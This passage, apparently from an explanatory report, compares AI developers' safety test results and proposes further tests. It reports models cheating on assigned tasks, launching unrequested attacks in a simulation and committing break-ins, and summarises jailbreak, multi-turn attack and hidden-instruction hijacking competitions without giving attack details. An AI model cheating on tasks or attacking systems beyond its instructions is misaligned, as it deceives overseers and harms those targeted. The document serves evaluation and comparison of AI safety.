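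| Test | Between developers | Within one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan) | 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 | Google: 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Resistance to attack, higher is better (F5 Labs) | 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.25 for Grok 4.3 | xAI: 16.25 for Grok 4.3, 93.31 for Grok 4.7 High |
| Success of attacks over several messages (Cisco) | 7.89% to 88.30% across the 15 models | xAI: 44.83 points between two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast |
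| Unrequested attacks in a simulation (UK AI Security Institute) | No comparison published | OpenAI: 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra |
| Price of a universal jailbreak (Timm and colleagues) | $58 for Grok 4.5, above $14,000 for Claude and GPT | None found in two versions each of Claude and GPT, many in both Grok 4.3 and 4.5 |

In the tests for cheating and resistance to attack, results vary at least as much within one company as between the companies shown. In Cisco's test, switching one model's reasoning mode on or off changed its result by more than half the range across all 15 models. Customers of a product built on that model might not know that the mode was switched off.

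These are extreme cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are different kinds of model. FAR.AI's tests are the main evidence of a lasting difference, because the gap persisted over two versions. But xAI may since have caught up. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 entered F5's index at the bottom in August. Grok 4.7 later reached third place, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5. F5 uses its own attacks, so FAR.AI would have to repeat its test to confirm the improvement. Grok 4.7 still cheated on half of Gray Swan's tasks, so xAI seems to have fixed only one of the two weaknesses.

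Practices change from year to year too. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had disclosed more about its risk assessments than in the previous edition of the institute's AI Safety Index. Seven months later, xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey.

Such swings weaken the case for using reputation to choose which company should lead. The careful developer is still the better choice on average, but the hypothetical fivefold difference between the developers' own contributions could easily disappear for any particular model.

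### Tests that would settle it

Testing every developer's models on the same tasks would show whether the company or the model matters more. Gray Swan's results are almost enough for a first attempt at measuring how much of the variation is between companies and how much is between models from the same company. Gray Swan had tested 54 models on chemical and biological misuse but only 20 on cheating. For loss of control, the UK institute could run its simulation on every leading developer's models and publish the results side by side.

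Companies are willing to take part in some shared testing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Their co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes, but nobody from Google or xAI. Lack of time is a more serious obstacle. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and larger tests are becoming too expensive to build.

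Security needs a different kind of test, in which skilled attackers would try to copy each company's weights, with its permission and under the same rules, and report how far they got. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord commits its signatories to outside assessments of their safety practices. However, the assessors report to a committee of each company's board, and the four commitments don't include publishing the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may be legally risky because a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow their products' improvement.

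The easiest test is to check whether ratings predict behaviour. The AI Safety Index ranks the four American companies with results on cheating in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI. If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, the order on Gray Swan's test is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, and the rank correlation is 0.8. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents it, Google drops below xAI and the correlation is 0.6. Four companies are far too few to show whether ratings predict behaviour, since a random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.8 about one time in six.

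A better check would compare the July 2026 grades with each company's break-ins per 100,000 test runs a year later. The same outside group would have to count the break-ins from the companies' own logs, because developers sometimes learn what their models have done only afterwards, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) pointed out after the Hugging Face attack. With all nine companies, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more would be unlikely by chance. The correlation might still reflect how capable each company's agents were, so the group would also have to compare models of similar ability.

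None of these tests would measure the risk all developers share, since MIRI and Amodei disagree about systems that don't exist yet. Developers could get some evidence by predicting, before they test a new model, how often it will cheat or attack something it shouldn't. If the careful companies' predictions stayed accurate as models improved, that would support Amodei's claim that studying current models makes later ones safer. If every company's predictions failed at about the same point, more of the risk would be shared than the ratings suggest.
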